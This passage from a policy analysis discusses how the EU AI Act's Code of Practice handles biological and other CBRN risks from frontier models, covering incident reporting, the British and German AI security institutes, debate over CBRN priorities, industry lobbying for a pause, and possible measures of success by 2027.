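More active officials would solve only part of the problem. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A foiled biological plot, for example, has no reporting deadline if nobody gets hurt. A company would also have better reasons to keep such a plot off its blog than a hacking incident, so the Commission might never learn about it.

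Critics have had more success on whistleblowing. Torchio and Goodger regretted that the final Code dropped protections for whistleblowers. The Code's own drafters asked for a dedicated reporting channel, which the Commission opened in August.

### Should the EU copy the British institute?

The drafters admired how Britain hires. They pointed out that the AI Security Institute "does not even have regulation to enforce", yet had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It did so by paying unusually well for a government body, making decisions quickly and sending recruiters to California. Torchio and Goodger also presented it as an example to follow and said it had 250 employees. Both wanted a stronger AI Office, a more modest goal than a new institute.

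In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) sorted possible joint work between the AI Office and the British institute into four levels, from close collaboration to deliberate separation. Marta Ziosi, one of the Code's drafters, was a co-author. In biology, the natural exchange would be British expertise for the EU's legal right to see inside models. But the AI Office has to keep company secrets and the British testers have to keep state secrets, so neither could share everything the other wanted.

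Germany has gone furthest towards copying the British model. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to establish an AI security institute, according to Pralle, Frei and colleagues. Bitkom, a German technology industry group, wants it to follow the British approach "as closely as possible", The Decoder reported. Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, sees the British institute as a template for other countries if they set up their own institutes well. But the German institute's stated goal is to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity, so it may do little work on biological risk.

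The nearest thing to an EU-wide institute is part of a Commission cybersecurity plan from 7 July. According to Breached.Company (2026), the EU intends to build its own capacity to evaluate advanced models before they reach the European market. Since the AI Act probably doesn't let the Commission demand a model before release, companies would presumably have to volunteer theirs. The EU would then have voluntary testing before release, much like Britain's, and compulsory testing afterwards. That combination would be sensible for biological risk if the new testers included biologists.

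### Does CBRN risk belong on the list?

Some advisers thought the drafters had focused first on the wrong risks. In December 2024, CDT Europe (2024), a Brussels group that defends rights in technology policy, found no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much CBRN risk beyond that posed by existing technologies. It wanted companies to put more effort into addressing discrimination, privacy violations and sexual abuse images, where the evidence of harm was much stronger.

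Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) called CBRN risk "a remote concern". The company suspected that the draft list followed the priorities of a few large developers, who had already written policies on those subjects. It argued that smaller developers would struggle to comply, because there was little shared science for them to build on. (Many of them publish their models on Hugging Face's own platform.)

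One of the Code's recitals offers a partial reply by invoking the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess because the data are missing or poor. On that view, weak evidence is a reason to test a model, especially if the worst case is a pandemic. But a company can't use the principle to work out how much to spend on biology and how much on everything else.

Since then, the Boston trial has given CDT Europe's view some support, but the virology results for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 count against it. The warning is Anthropic's own judgment, as Hugging Face would presumably point out. Even so, "remote" was a much more reasonable description in 2024 than it is now.

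CDT Europe also worried about the effect on legitimate science, since work on a vaccine can look a lot like work on a weapon. The final Code encourages "mitigating biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Anthropic's relaxed filter on Opus 5.5 suggests this is achievable.

The argument about priorities continued until the end of the drafting. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that companies still did not have to assess discrimination. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters thought that businesses using a model should answer for such harms, because the developer can't foresee every use. That reasoning also supports keeping CBRN on the list, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon may be using the developer's own product, with no other business in a position to stop them.

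Under the final Code, only four named risks, including CBRN, are compulsory in every assessment. Torchio and Goodger wrote that the Code no longer distinguishes between systemic risks. They are partly right, because it dropped the earlier two-tier list and companies now have to consider whether their models threaten fundamental rights.

### The campaign for a pause

Papadatos reported that shortly before the Code came out, 46 chief executives asked the EU to pause the duties for general-purpose models for two years. Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. In *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of model providers had welcomed some clarifications but were still dissatisfied. The Trump administration also lobbied against the Code.

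Some European politicians also wanted a delay. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for one in June 2025, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. In September, Mario Draghi, who had written an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, suggested that the EU pause its rules on high-risk uses of AI. Neither was mainly concerned with rules on weapons.

The amending law of 2026 gave them much of what they wanted. It postponed the rules for most high-risk uses to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028. It also tightened the law by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

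The law changed little for general-purpose models beyond the formal status of codes of practice, and enforcement still began in August 2026. So the 46 executives didn't get their pause for frontier models, although companies that make AI for hiring or medical devices got more time.

This difference makes sense because companies with high-risk products were waiting for technical standards that could take up to three years to write, while frontier developers already had a finished Code. The competitiveness argument is also weaker for biological safety, because the duties fall on a few large companies that were already doing much of the testing.

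Companies won some concessions earlier. The final Code dropped a requirement that they assess whether their own safety measures were adequate, and the AI Office promised to be lenient with signatories in the first year. ALLAI complained that the drafting had relied heavily on what companies already did. Torchio and Goodger cited a report that industry had privileged access to the Commission, but they still called the result an acceptable compromise, partly because the Code kept outside testing.

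### What would count as success by August 2027?

Models released before 2 August 2025 have to comply by 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. This deadline covers OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, if they are still on sale by then. They will be more than two years old and far less capable than the newest models, so the deadline may do little for biological safety. But Torchio and Goodger also expect the first review of the Code by 2027, so that year is a natural time to judge the rules.

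No camp seems to have published a test of success for CBRN risk. The table shows what their arguments imply.

| Camp | Success | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The drafters | Officials can tell from each Model Report why a frontier model's biological risk is acceptable | Reports on hundreds of mediocre models leave officials no time for the dangerous ones |
| Advisers who want stricter rules | The AI Office has a common biological threshold, sees results before release and has tested a model itself | The Commission learns of a biological near miss from the press |
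| Companies and governments that want lighter rules | Companies can reuse the tests they already run, and Europeans get new models on time | Paperwork delays a model in Europe without making it any safer |
| Advisers who doubt the priority of CBRN | Independent studies show how much models add to the existing risk, and filters leave ordinary science alone | Companies spend heavily on unlikely attacks and neglect discrimination |

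A year without an attack would not show whether the rules work. If they halved the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted biological attack from 2 percent to 1 percent, the benefit would be large, but the chance of a year without one would rise only from 98 to 99 percent, and nobody could detect the difference. The camps will have to judge the rules by changes in tests, thresholds and safeguards, which the Commission could describe publicly without revealing anything useful to an attacker.
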